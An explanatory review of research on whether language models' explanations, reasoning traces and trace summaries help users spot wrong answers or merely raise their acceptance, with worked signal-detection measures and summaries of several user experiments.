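# How language models' explanations and visible reasoning affect whether users accept their answers

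## What do users see when a language model explains itself, and how is the effect measured?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text that someone gives it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When users ask a question, these chatbots usually give reasons along with the answer, such as supporting facts or the steps of a calculation. Since September 2024 developers have also offered reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and some products let users read that working or a shortened form of it. All these models still make mistakes, and the text accompanying a wrong answer can be as fluent as that accompanying a right one. Researchers therefore study whether the reasons help people spot wrong answers or simply make them agree more.

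Research on "explainable AI" predates language models and grew up around specialised programs, such as image classifiers. Designers wanted to show users how an opaque system worked, typically with a heat map over the picture or a list of the factors that weighed most. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, argue that language models change the task. A language model already produces ordinary prose, and it will supply a palatable explanation for any answer, with no guarantee that the explanation is correct or describes how the model reached the answer.

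An explanation, also called a rationale, is text that gives reasons for an answer, whether or not those reasons produced the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in much the same way, for text that describes why the answer is correct but not necessarily why the model gave it.

### Four kinds of display

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, includes the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?" The answer, the largest whole number that divides both, is 21.

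A bare answer is the answer alone, such as "21". A programmer can get one by telling the model to leave out everything else. Experiments usually use bare answers as the baseline.

A post-hoc explanation justifies an answer that has already been reached. Here it might read, "21 divides both numbers, since 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22, and 51 and 22 have no common factor." This proves the answer but doesn't show how anyone found the number 21. The model may write the explanation as the rest of its own reply, or a researcher may give a model the question and the finished answer and ask it to justify the answer. The explanation can come from a different model than the answer did. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 answered the questions and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations.

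A reasoning trace is the full, unedited text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. It is a kind of chain of thought, the term for any step-by-step text that a model writes before answering. An ordinary model will write a chain of thought if the user asks it to think step by step, while developers train reasoning models to write one without being asked. An invented trace for this question might read: "462 is even, 1071 is odd, so 2 is out. Try 7. That gives 153 and 66. Both divide by 3, leaving 51 and 22. Nothing shared there. So 7 × 3 = 21. Check it with Euclid: 1071 less twice 462 is 147, 462 less three times 147 is 21, and 21 goes into 147. Fine." Real traces can be much longer. OpenAI tells programmers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

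A trace summary is a shorter, rewritten version of the trace that users see instead of the original. Anthropic's guide prints a summary for this question that names the Euclidean algorithm, lists three divisions and ends with 21. If the model had first tried 7 and then 3, as in the invented trace, the summary could leave out those attempts and no reader would know. Anthropic uses a separate model to write the summaries. Palod and colleagues did the same in their study, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to summarize R1's traces.

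The layout of the reasoning can also vary. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from the "reasoning representation", the form in which the user sees it. The same solution can appear as a plain sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a series of smaller problems.

### What products have shown

OpenAI set the pattern in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, which showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the company's reasons. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating the user, and believed this would work only if nobody trained the chain to follow company policy or please users. It also did not want to show users a chain of thought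 that lacked this training. It cited user experience and competitive advantage as further reasons, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

*Reasoning Revealed* reported that an early web preview of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, displayed its reasoning steps, while OpenAI's preview of o1 hid its own. DeepSeek (2025) released the finished R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that let anyone use and adapt it. According to the press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, programmers could get the chain of thought through the API, the interface by which other software calls the model.

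Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full text of its reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, in the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. In *Extended thinking*, Anthropic justified the summaries by saying that they prevent misuse without reducing the models' capability.

By late 2026 three of the four developers withheld the raw trace of their hosted models:

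- OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning through its API, and sends a summary only if the programmer asks for one. In its sample exchange about the capital of France, the summary runs to a heading and four sentences, and the answer to one. The exception is gpt-oss, a family of models that others can download and run themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass the raw text on.
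- Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. Its newer models, among them Claude Opus 5.5, leave out even the summary unless the programmer requests it. Several of them may also refuse a user who tries to get the internal reasoning written into the reply.
- Google's API outputs summaries and never the full thoughts, as Google's *Gemini thinking* puts it. A newer Japanese edition, Google's *Gemini の思考*, adds that only the final output comes back by default. The reasoning itself travels as an encrypted signature.
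- DeepSeek still returns the chain of thought in a field next to the answer, with thinking switched on by default, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

These guides cover what a programmer's software receives, and whoever builds an app decides how much of it users see. Palod and colleagues say that users of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's products see summaries of the reasoning. An experiment with raw R1 traces therefore tests a display that DeepSeek offers but the other three companies withhold for their hosted models. If an app shows no reasoning, users still see any explanation the model includes in its reply.

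### Faithful, plausible, relied upon

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the answer, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Neither property implies the other, and neither guarantees that the answer is right.

The divisor question shows how faithfulness differs from correctness and plausibility. Suppose the user had added "I think it's 21", and the model adopted that answer and then wrote the proof with 51 and 22. The proof would be correct and plausible but unfaithful, because the model took its answer from the user's remark, which the proof does not mention. Now suppose a model tries 7, finds that it works, and answers "7" without looking for further factors. A trace that records these steps is faithful, although the answer is wrong. This second case is more useful to the reader because the text shows the mistake. Whether displayed reasoning is faithful in practice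 is a separate empirical question, and several of the researchers named here do not assume that it is.

Faithfulness describes how a text relates to the model, while the remaining terms describe what the reader does. Reliance means adopting the model's answer as one's own. Overreliance means adopting it when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so accepting every answer or rejecting every answer does not qualify.

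All three describe behaviour, which researchers have to record separately from what people say about their trust. A person can call a system untrustworthy and still accept its answer because they have nothing better, or praise an explanation and reject the answer. A more serious problem is that a trust rating given at the end of a session, such as 6 out of 7, doesn't show whether the person trusted the right answers. Preferences can also mislead. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the formats that people liked best were not the ones that best helped them find errors.

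Experiments record both what participants decide about an answer and how they rate it. Kim and colleagues recorded whether participants relied on the model's answer, how confident they were, and how they rated the response. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants first judged whether the model's answer was correct, then rated their trust in it and the helpfulness of the explanation. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, to give them a reason to look closely. The paper uses "false trust" to refer to these judgements, not to the ratings.

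Measures of behaviour can also mislead, because people can agree with a model without relying on it. Someone who knows the capital of France will agree with a model that says Paris, whether or not it gives an explanation. Kim and colleagues used difficult questions in their main experiment. In a preliminary study, they asked participants beforehand whether they knew any of the answers, so that they could replace those questions. Palod and colleagues gave problems from the entrance examination for India's institutes of technology to high-school graduates, who could follow an argument in physics or mathematics but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Such designs provide less evidence about people who are able to check a model's answers.

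### Separating agreement from discernment

Most of the information comes from two proportions. H is the share of right answers that users accept, and F is the share of wrong answers that they accept, also called the rate of overreliance. Neither measures good judgement on its own, because a user can get a perfect H of 100% by accepting every answer or a perfect F of 0% by rejecting every answer.

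Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each answer seems more or less likely to be right, and that the user accepts any answer above a certain cut-off. Right answers may seem better on average than wrong ones, with a good deal of overlap. An explanation can increase the difference between the two groups, or it can make all answers seem better, which has the same effect as lowering the cut-off.

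The formulas use a function called z, which turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It gives the point below which that proportion of the curve lies, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. With it:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The first quantity, d' (read "d-prime"), measures discrimination, which is how well a user's acceptances separate right answers from wrong ones. It is zero when the user accepts both at the same rate. The second, c, measures bias. It is zero when the user leans neither way and negative when the user has an acceptance bias, a general tendency to accept answers whatever their quality. The two quantities cleanly separate discrimination from bias only if the bell curves for right and wrong answers have the same width.

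In an invented example, users judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers, first with no explanation and then with one of two kinds of explanation, A or B. "Accuracy" is the share of the 200 answers that they judge correctly.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Explanation A | 75 | 55 | 60% | 0.55 | −0.40 |
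| Explanation B | 75 | 30 | 72.5% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

With explanation A, users accept 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 60%. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, d', barely changes. z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.55) is 0.13, and the difference between the unrounded values is 0.55, compared with 0.51 before. c drops from zero to −0.40 because users accept more answers of both kinds. With explanation B, users accept the same 15 additional right answers but also reject 10 wrong ones that they would have accepted, and d' more than doubles.

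A and B would score the same in a study that measured only acceptance of right answers, but A would score higher, with 130 acceptances to 105, if the study counted every acceptance as a success.

Published papers also use other summary measures. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the example it is 40% without an explanation, 42% with A and 29% with B. A looks nearly harmless on this measure, even though it raises the number of wrong answers users accept from 40 to 55. The share barely changes because users also accept more right answers. The paper also reports recall, which is H, and precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. When a study contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, readers can calculate F as H × (1 − precision) / precision, and then calculate d' and c from H and F.

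Accuracy and false trust also depend on the mix of right and wrong answers, whereas d' and c do not, as long as users behave the same way. If the acceptance rates in the example stay the same but the model is right 180 times out of 200, users without an explanation still judge 60% of the answers correctly. With A they now judge 72% correctly, but only because they say yes more often to a model that is usually right, and they still accept 55% of its errors. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right and four wrong answers for a related reason. With a nearly perfect model, even people who accept everything are seldom wrong, and every kind of explanation looks good.

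Small samples make these measures less reliable. If the judgements in the example were independent, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two d' values by about 0.26, so the rise from 0.51 to 0.55 could easily be noise. A participant who sees only four right answers may accept all four, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. Researchers can move such extreme proportions slightly away from 0 or 1, or pool everyone's judgements before calculating d'. Pooling mixes trusting people with sceptical ones, which tends to make discrimination look weaker than it is in any one of them.

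## Do written explanations make people accept wrong answers?

Before ChatGPT, a number of experiments had seemed to show that explanations help people make better decisions with a computer's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in almost all of these experiments the AI was better at the task than the people. In that situation, simply agreeing with the AI more often raises people's accuracy. In one experiment, people telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help from a program that scored 87% alone.

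### Early experiments

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three tasks at which the program and the people were about equally good. In two, participants decided whether a beer review or a book review was positive or negative. The third used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and around 100 completed the task in each condition. Everyone who had help saw the program's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the program's answer. For the LSAT, the researchers found no software that could write a reasonable argument, so one of them wrote explanations of up to two sentences, drawing on a test-preparation book and making up supporting arguments for the wrong options. The LSAT explanations are the most like a chatbot's, although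 a person wrote them.

Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without them and 88% with them. But explanations that defended only the program's choice improved people's decisions when the program was right, and made them worse on the beer reviews and the LSAT when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the program was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes there were easy for a person to see. Participants found out after every item whether they had been right, so they may have learned to ignore the program after a few obvious mistakes.

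The content of the explanation also matters. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested a program that looks up answers to factual questions in Wikipedia. Each of 525 crowdworkers judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. They gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. People who heard the answer and the program's confidence accepted 40% of the wrong answers. Those who also read the Wikipedia sentence containing the answer accepted 32%, and those who read the whole passage accepted 30%. The written explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, since acceptance of right answers also rose, from roughly 76% to 81% and 85% respectively (estimated from the reported accuracy).

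However, the evidence in this experiment was unusually informative. It came word for word from Wikipedia, so nobody had written it to defend the answer. The researchers had also removed questions that the program answered correctly but with a passage that did not support the answer, which made an irrelevant passage a good sign of a mistake. Reading instead of listening might explain part of the difference, but a spoken Wikipedia sentence also lowered acceptance of wrong answers, to 34%. A spoken summary of the same length, which the researchers wrote to justify the answer, did not lower it significantly.

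People accepted nearly a third of the wrong answers even with evidence on the screen. In 60 to 65% of the errors that González and colleagues analysed, the explanation sounded plausible but did not address the question. For example, the program named Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, with 37% confidence, and quoted a sentence that describes him as a Portuguese priest and friar but does not mention adoption. Most of the remaining errors involved a passage that repeated words from the question.

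The first language models that could write their own reasons did not produce very helpful ones. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, asked people a question, showed them a rationale from GPT-3 or one of two smaller models, and asked the question again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers counted the majority answer. On yes/no questions that require several facts, 18% of the rationales changed a wrong answer to a right one, and 35% were followed by a wrong answer. The researchers call the second group misleading, but it includes questions that people had already got wrong before reading the rationale, so the 35% doesn't measure how often a rationale did harm.

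One of their examples shows that a rationale can persuade readers even when it contains a factual error. A model was asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. Its rationale said that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The movement actually flourished in the 1920s, more than two centuries later than the model's date. After reading this rationale, readers who had first answered "no" switched to "yes", which is correct.

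### Separating the explanation from the answer

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran one of the first experiments with ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. They took 200 claims, half of them true, from a collection that crowdworkers had written to fool other people. Sixteen participants judged 20 claims each without help. Another 16 did so with a paragraph from ChatGPT that said whether the claim was true and explained why, using ten Wikipedia passages the researchers had supplied. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

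People judged whether claims were true or false with 59% accuracy without help and 74% accuracy with ChatGPT's explanation. When ChatGPT was right, accuracy was 87% with the explanation and 61% without it. When ChatGPT was wrong, accuracy was 35% with the explanation and 49% without it. Because each claim was either true or false, the 35% score means readers accepted ChatGPT's wrong verdict 65% of the time. They accepted right verdicts more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart, but they spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones.

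Participants also wrote down how they had reached each decision. The two most common reasons were that ChatGPT's explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted from the Wikipedia passages, and that they knew nothing about the topic and so would just trust ChatGPT. People gave the first reason even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself, while mistaken rejections of right explanations were mostly based on people's own knowledge or a guess. One person judged a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz to be true because they thought they remembered it from a tour of the prison.

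The fall from 49% to 35% measures the combined effect of ChatGPT's verdict and its reasons, because the participants without help saw neither. People might have followed a bare "this claim is false" just as often, so the fall doesn't show that explanations cause overreliance, although it is often what people have in mind when they say so. The figure is also imprecise, because 16 people per group judging 20 claims each, with ChatGPT wrong on 22% of them, would yield only about 70 judgements per group on wrong verdicts.

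Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without explanations, which removes the first of these problems. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Half of the responses included an explanation, and half included links to sources. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once. The researchers registered their design and analysis before collecting data. To produce the explanations, they asked GPT-4o why a given answer was correct, using the same kind of prompt for the right and wrong answers to each question. All the explanations were therefore post-hoc. The researchers then deleted the explanations to create the versions without them.

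These are the results for responses without links:

| | Right answer, bare | Right answer, explained | Wrong answer, bare | Wrong answer, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed with Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in their own answer (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

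Participants rated the justification for wrong answers as highly as the justification for right ones. They also became less interested in asking follow-up questions, by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong. Outside the laboratory, a follow-up question is one way a user might find out that an answer is wrong. (In the experiment, participants could write one, but Theta did not reply.) Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had not followed Theta's answer when it came without an explanation, and one of them complained that "one sentence answers felt incomplete".

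### How much of the overreliance comes from the explanation?

In responses without links to sources, explanations raised agreement by 11.0 percentage points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped people tell the two apart, because Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the increases. The signal-detection measure of discrimination, d', went from −0.33 to −0.17, but if the judgements were independent, chance alone would typically shift the difference between those values by about 0.16, which is nearly the whole change. When both versions of a response carried links, the increase was larger for wrong answers, with agreement rising from 68.2% to 76.9%, compared with 73.4% to 79.9% for right answers. Across both sets, explanations raised agreement by about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones. This pattern fits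 a general push towards agreement better than a gain in discrimination, as does the change in the bias measure c from −0.61 to −0.86 in the responses without links.

The negative values of d' mean that participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, with or without an explanation. This happened because of how Kim and colleagues chose their questions. They tried out 32 on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so for each of the 12, most people in the pilot had picked the wrong one without help. Theta's wrong answers therefore usually matched what people already believed. One of the questions was "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" (The true share is about half.)

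Going by the pilot, more than half of the 78.2% who agreed with a wrong answer shown without an explanation might have given that answer anyway, so not all of them were deferring to the machine. Because agreement was already high, an explanation also had less room to raise it, which may account for part of the gap between 4.6 and 11.0 points.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that explanations make people more likely to agree with an answer whether it is right or wrong, and that the effect is at least as large when the answer is right. Most of the overreliance on wrong answers was present even without an explanation. In responses without links, explanations increased it by 4.6 points. That is about one and a half times the standard error, on a rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent, so this increase alone could be due to chance. The 8.7-point increase in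 responses with links is less likely to be due to chance. People's own accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, rose slightly in the responses without links, from 44.5% to 47.7%.

The explanations are still not safe, because an explained wrong answer that matches what people already believe leaves them more confident and less curious. The experiment does not show how often an explained wrong answer would lead people to abandon a correct one, which may matter more in practice. Testing that would require questions that most people initially answer correctly, and Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded those.

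In their preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9. Their confidence in those 9 cases averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly above the 5.97 average when they agreed with a right answer. ChatGPT explained its answers by default, so the study couldn't compare these results with answers given without explanations. But one participant said that "the more explanation it [ChatGPT] can provide me", the more they would be able to rely on it.

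### Later experiments

Newer experiments on other tasks mostly find the same effect. Palod and colleagues found that participants judged more answers to physics and mathematics problems correct when a post-hoc explanation came with them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received advice from an AI that combines several types of data, some with an explanation in ordinary language and some without. Participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without, a significant difference. They followed wrong advice 62.3% of the time with explanations and 60.0% without, which was not significant.

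The difference between those two effects was not significant either (p = 0.387), so the results do not establish that explanations help with right advice and do no harm with wrong advice. The paper explicitly warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The pattern is the same as for the responses without links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, though the effect is smaller. The average of correct decisions improved by between 2.1 and 3.8 points, which on its own would have made the explanations look mildly beneficial.

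An explanation may be less likely to push people toward a wrong answer when it is not written in sentences. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, had people judge whether short news items were true, first unaided and then after seeing an AI's prediction. When the prediction was wrong, people's final judgement matched it about 61% of the time, whether or not the words that had influenced the prediction were highlighted. The study had few wrong predictions per condition, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Bansal and colleagues, however, did find harm from highlighted words in beer reviews.

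*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the clearest counterexample. Participants answering LSAT questions saw either an AI's choice of answer alone or that choice with a language model's explanation. When the AI was right, 89.2% agreed with it if they saw the explanation, compared with 62.5% if they didn't. When the AI was wrong, the explanation also raised the share who found the right answer, from 27.5% to 47.5%, so a greater tendency to accept the AI's answers cannot explain both results.

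One possible reason is that readers can check the logic of an explanation for an LSAT question against the passage and the options, which contain everything needed to answer it. Someone who reads that Brazil has 213 million inhabitants has nothing on the page to compare the number with. This would also fit what Si and colleagues' participants wrote about not knowing the topic.

But Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and they found that explanations made people worse at dealing with the program's mistakes. The results may differ partly because they compared answers with explanations to answers with a confidence score, a stricter test than a comparison to answers alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, showing the AI's predicted probabilities without any explanation raised the share of its mistakes that participants corrected to 35.0%. Expert explanations brought it to 36.2%,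 and only the language model's explanations did much better, at 47.5%.

When people can check an AI's explanation against source documents, many find the documents more useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 crowdworkers could open the documents that the AI had used. Most named these documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had also seen an explanation. Those who reported relying more on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who reported relying on it less were more likely to use the documents. This is a correlation. Explanations may lead people to rely on the AI, or people who already trust the AI may see no need to look further.

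## What makes an explanation convincing?

When Kim and colleagues asked people to rate the justifications for right and wrong answers, the average ratings were almost identical, so whatever persuaded these readers was present in both. They may have responded to the amount of text, or simply to being given a reason. Smooth prose may persuade readers who lack the time or knowledge to check it. Readers may also decide first whether they believe the conclusion, then judge the reasoning to match.

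Psychologists studied these effects with human-written text before chatbots existed. Experiments with text from language models have tested only some of the effects, usually in combination with other factors.

### Length and detail

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the length of explanations. They showed 179 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer to each question, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Some people got multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, and others got trivia questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all three of which newer models have since overtaken.

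Full explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The researchers got shorter ones, with a median of 24 to 34 words, by telling the model to use as few words as possible. The shortest version gave no reason, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Each participant saw each question in only one version.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than when it came with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, was above 100 for short explanations compared with none, and 25 for long explanations compared with short ones.

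The model chose its answer before it wrote any of the explanations, so the long ones did not accompany better answers. Longer explanations also did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without a reason, with a Bayes factor of 0.23, which is moderate evidence of no difference.

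Both figures are probably low because the researchers also varied how sure the model sounded, regardless of whether it was right. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, 122 people distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which users don't see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations conveyed little of this information about which answers were doubtful.

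"I am not sure" made people less confident than "I am somewhat sure", and "I am sure" made them more confident. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at ratings where the wording matched the model's probability, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations. However, this was a reanalysis of existing ratings, and the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. The researchers attributed this to a lack of knowledge, since people could tell when to doubt the model but did not have a better answer themselves.

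The experiment shows that longer text from a language model makes readers more confident. It doesn't show whether they respond to the number of words or to the number of supporting details, because the longer explanations also contained more details. Older psychology research would predict either effect. According to the review in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people prefer longer explanations and explanations that include more causes.

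### The mere presence of a reason

In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. One excuse was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, since everyone uses a photocopier for that. Psychologists call such an excuse placebic, because it has the form of a reason but no content. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people noticed when a reason was missing but could be satisfied with an empty one if the favour was small. When the favour was more inconvenient, they paid attention to the reason's content. Valerie Folkes repeated the research in 1985 and described her results as only a partial replication.

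Letting someone go first is also very different from deciding whether an answer is true. Research on irrelevant neuroscience comes closer, because participants judge the explanation itself. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original study, which Deena Weisberg and colleagues published in 2008. Participants read about a psychological finding, such as people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. They then rated an explanation of the finding. Good explanations gave a cause, while bad ones just restated the finding. Some explanations of each kind also said that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe, which didn't help explain the finding.

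Adding neuroscience to bad explanations raised their ratings among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts rated good explanations lower when they contained neuroscience. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes another experiment, in which people compared a good explanation with a bad one. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

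Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation makes it mildly more convincing to people without expert knowledge. They also cite several experiments that rule out the added length as the cause. In their own online experiment with 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise.

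But their classroom results were the opposite. Over the years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the same finding on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's. A related claim, that pictures of the brain make an explanation more convincing, has less support. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate it.

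An empty explanation might satisfy people partly because it can make them feel they have understood something. According to *People's explanatory preferences*, this feeling often has little to do with whether the explanation is accurate, and people even prefer explanations that add an empty label. Molière mocked such labels with a doctor who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive power". People also overestimate how well they understand everyday things, and may discover this only when they have to explain how one works. An illusion of understanding would account for the higher confidence and fewer follow-up questions that Kim and colleagues observed, but they did not test what people had understood.

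*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested placebic text with language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 wrote explanations of a forecasting program's predictions of a household's weekly electricity use. One of the five experiments compared the effect of an explanation's content with the effect of simply having extra text. The researchers concluded that the presence of text, not its content, increased confidence.

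However, the readers in these experiments were also GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, standing in for people, and the increase in their confidence was not always clear. In the first experiment, the readers' average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with the program's data alone and 3.92 with the explanation added, not a significant difference. Their accuracy in estimating the size of the forecasting error was 41.7% without the explanation and 39.2% with it.

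Steyvers and colleagues came closest to testing whether empty explanations persuade human readers when they compared short explanations with none. A brief reason was enough to raise readers' confidence. But those reasons had real content, so the idea that an empty one would work just as well still rests on the older psychology research.

### Fluency and low effort

Checking a language model's text takes effort and often knowledge, so readers may use rules of thumb instead. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did not engage deeply with an AI's explanations and may instead have relied on fluent wording or superficial signs of expertise. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants in their own study used length as a rule of thumb.

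People who know a topic should have less need for such shortcuts. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reviews studies which found that plausible advice misleads people especially when they lack prior knowledge. But people may be poor judges of what they know. Among the participants who saw GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at spotting the model's mistakes than the others (AUC of 0.600 compared with 0.579).

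*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on effort. It uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

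In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to the chat got 71.0% right when the assistant was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They opened the chat on only about half of the questions. Assuming an unopened chat had no effect, a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the questions where people consulted it.

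People with access to the chat were also more confident in their answers (77.0%) than people working alone (65.3%). Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get wrong advice more often.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. The third offered some participants 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each question whether they were right. The table shows how often people who consulted the assistant adopted its answer, along with d' and c, which are calculated from the published rates.

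| | Adopted right answer | Adopted wrong answer | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

The third experiment supports the idea that low effort contributes to overreliance. With payment and feedback, people rejected far more wrong answers and accepted slightly more right ones, so they became better at telling the two apart. They received both together, so the experiment can't show which helped. Feedback may also have worked by revealing that the assistant was often wrong. Even with payment and feedback, people adopted more than half of the wrong answers they consulted.

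The results for time pressure are less clear. People in a hurry did not adopt wrong answers more often, and the change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones was not statistically significant. Across all three experiments, however, they were less likely to correct the assistant's wrong answers. They did so on 6.2% of the questions where it gave one, about 12 percentage points less often than people without a time limit.

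The adoption rates overstate how often the assistant changed people's minds. The assistant's wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so some participants would have given the same answer without the assistant. Shaw and Nave also counted every adopted wrong answer as cognitive surrender, including any that a participant had examined carefully without finding the error. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to adopt wrong answers in the first experiment, while those who trusted AI more adopted them more often.

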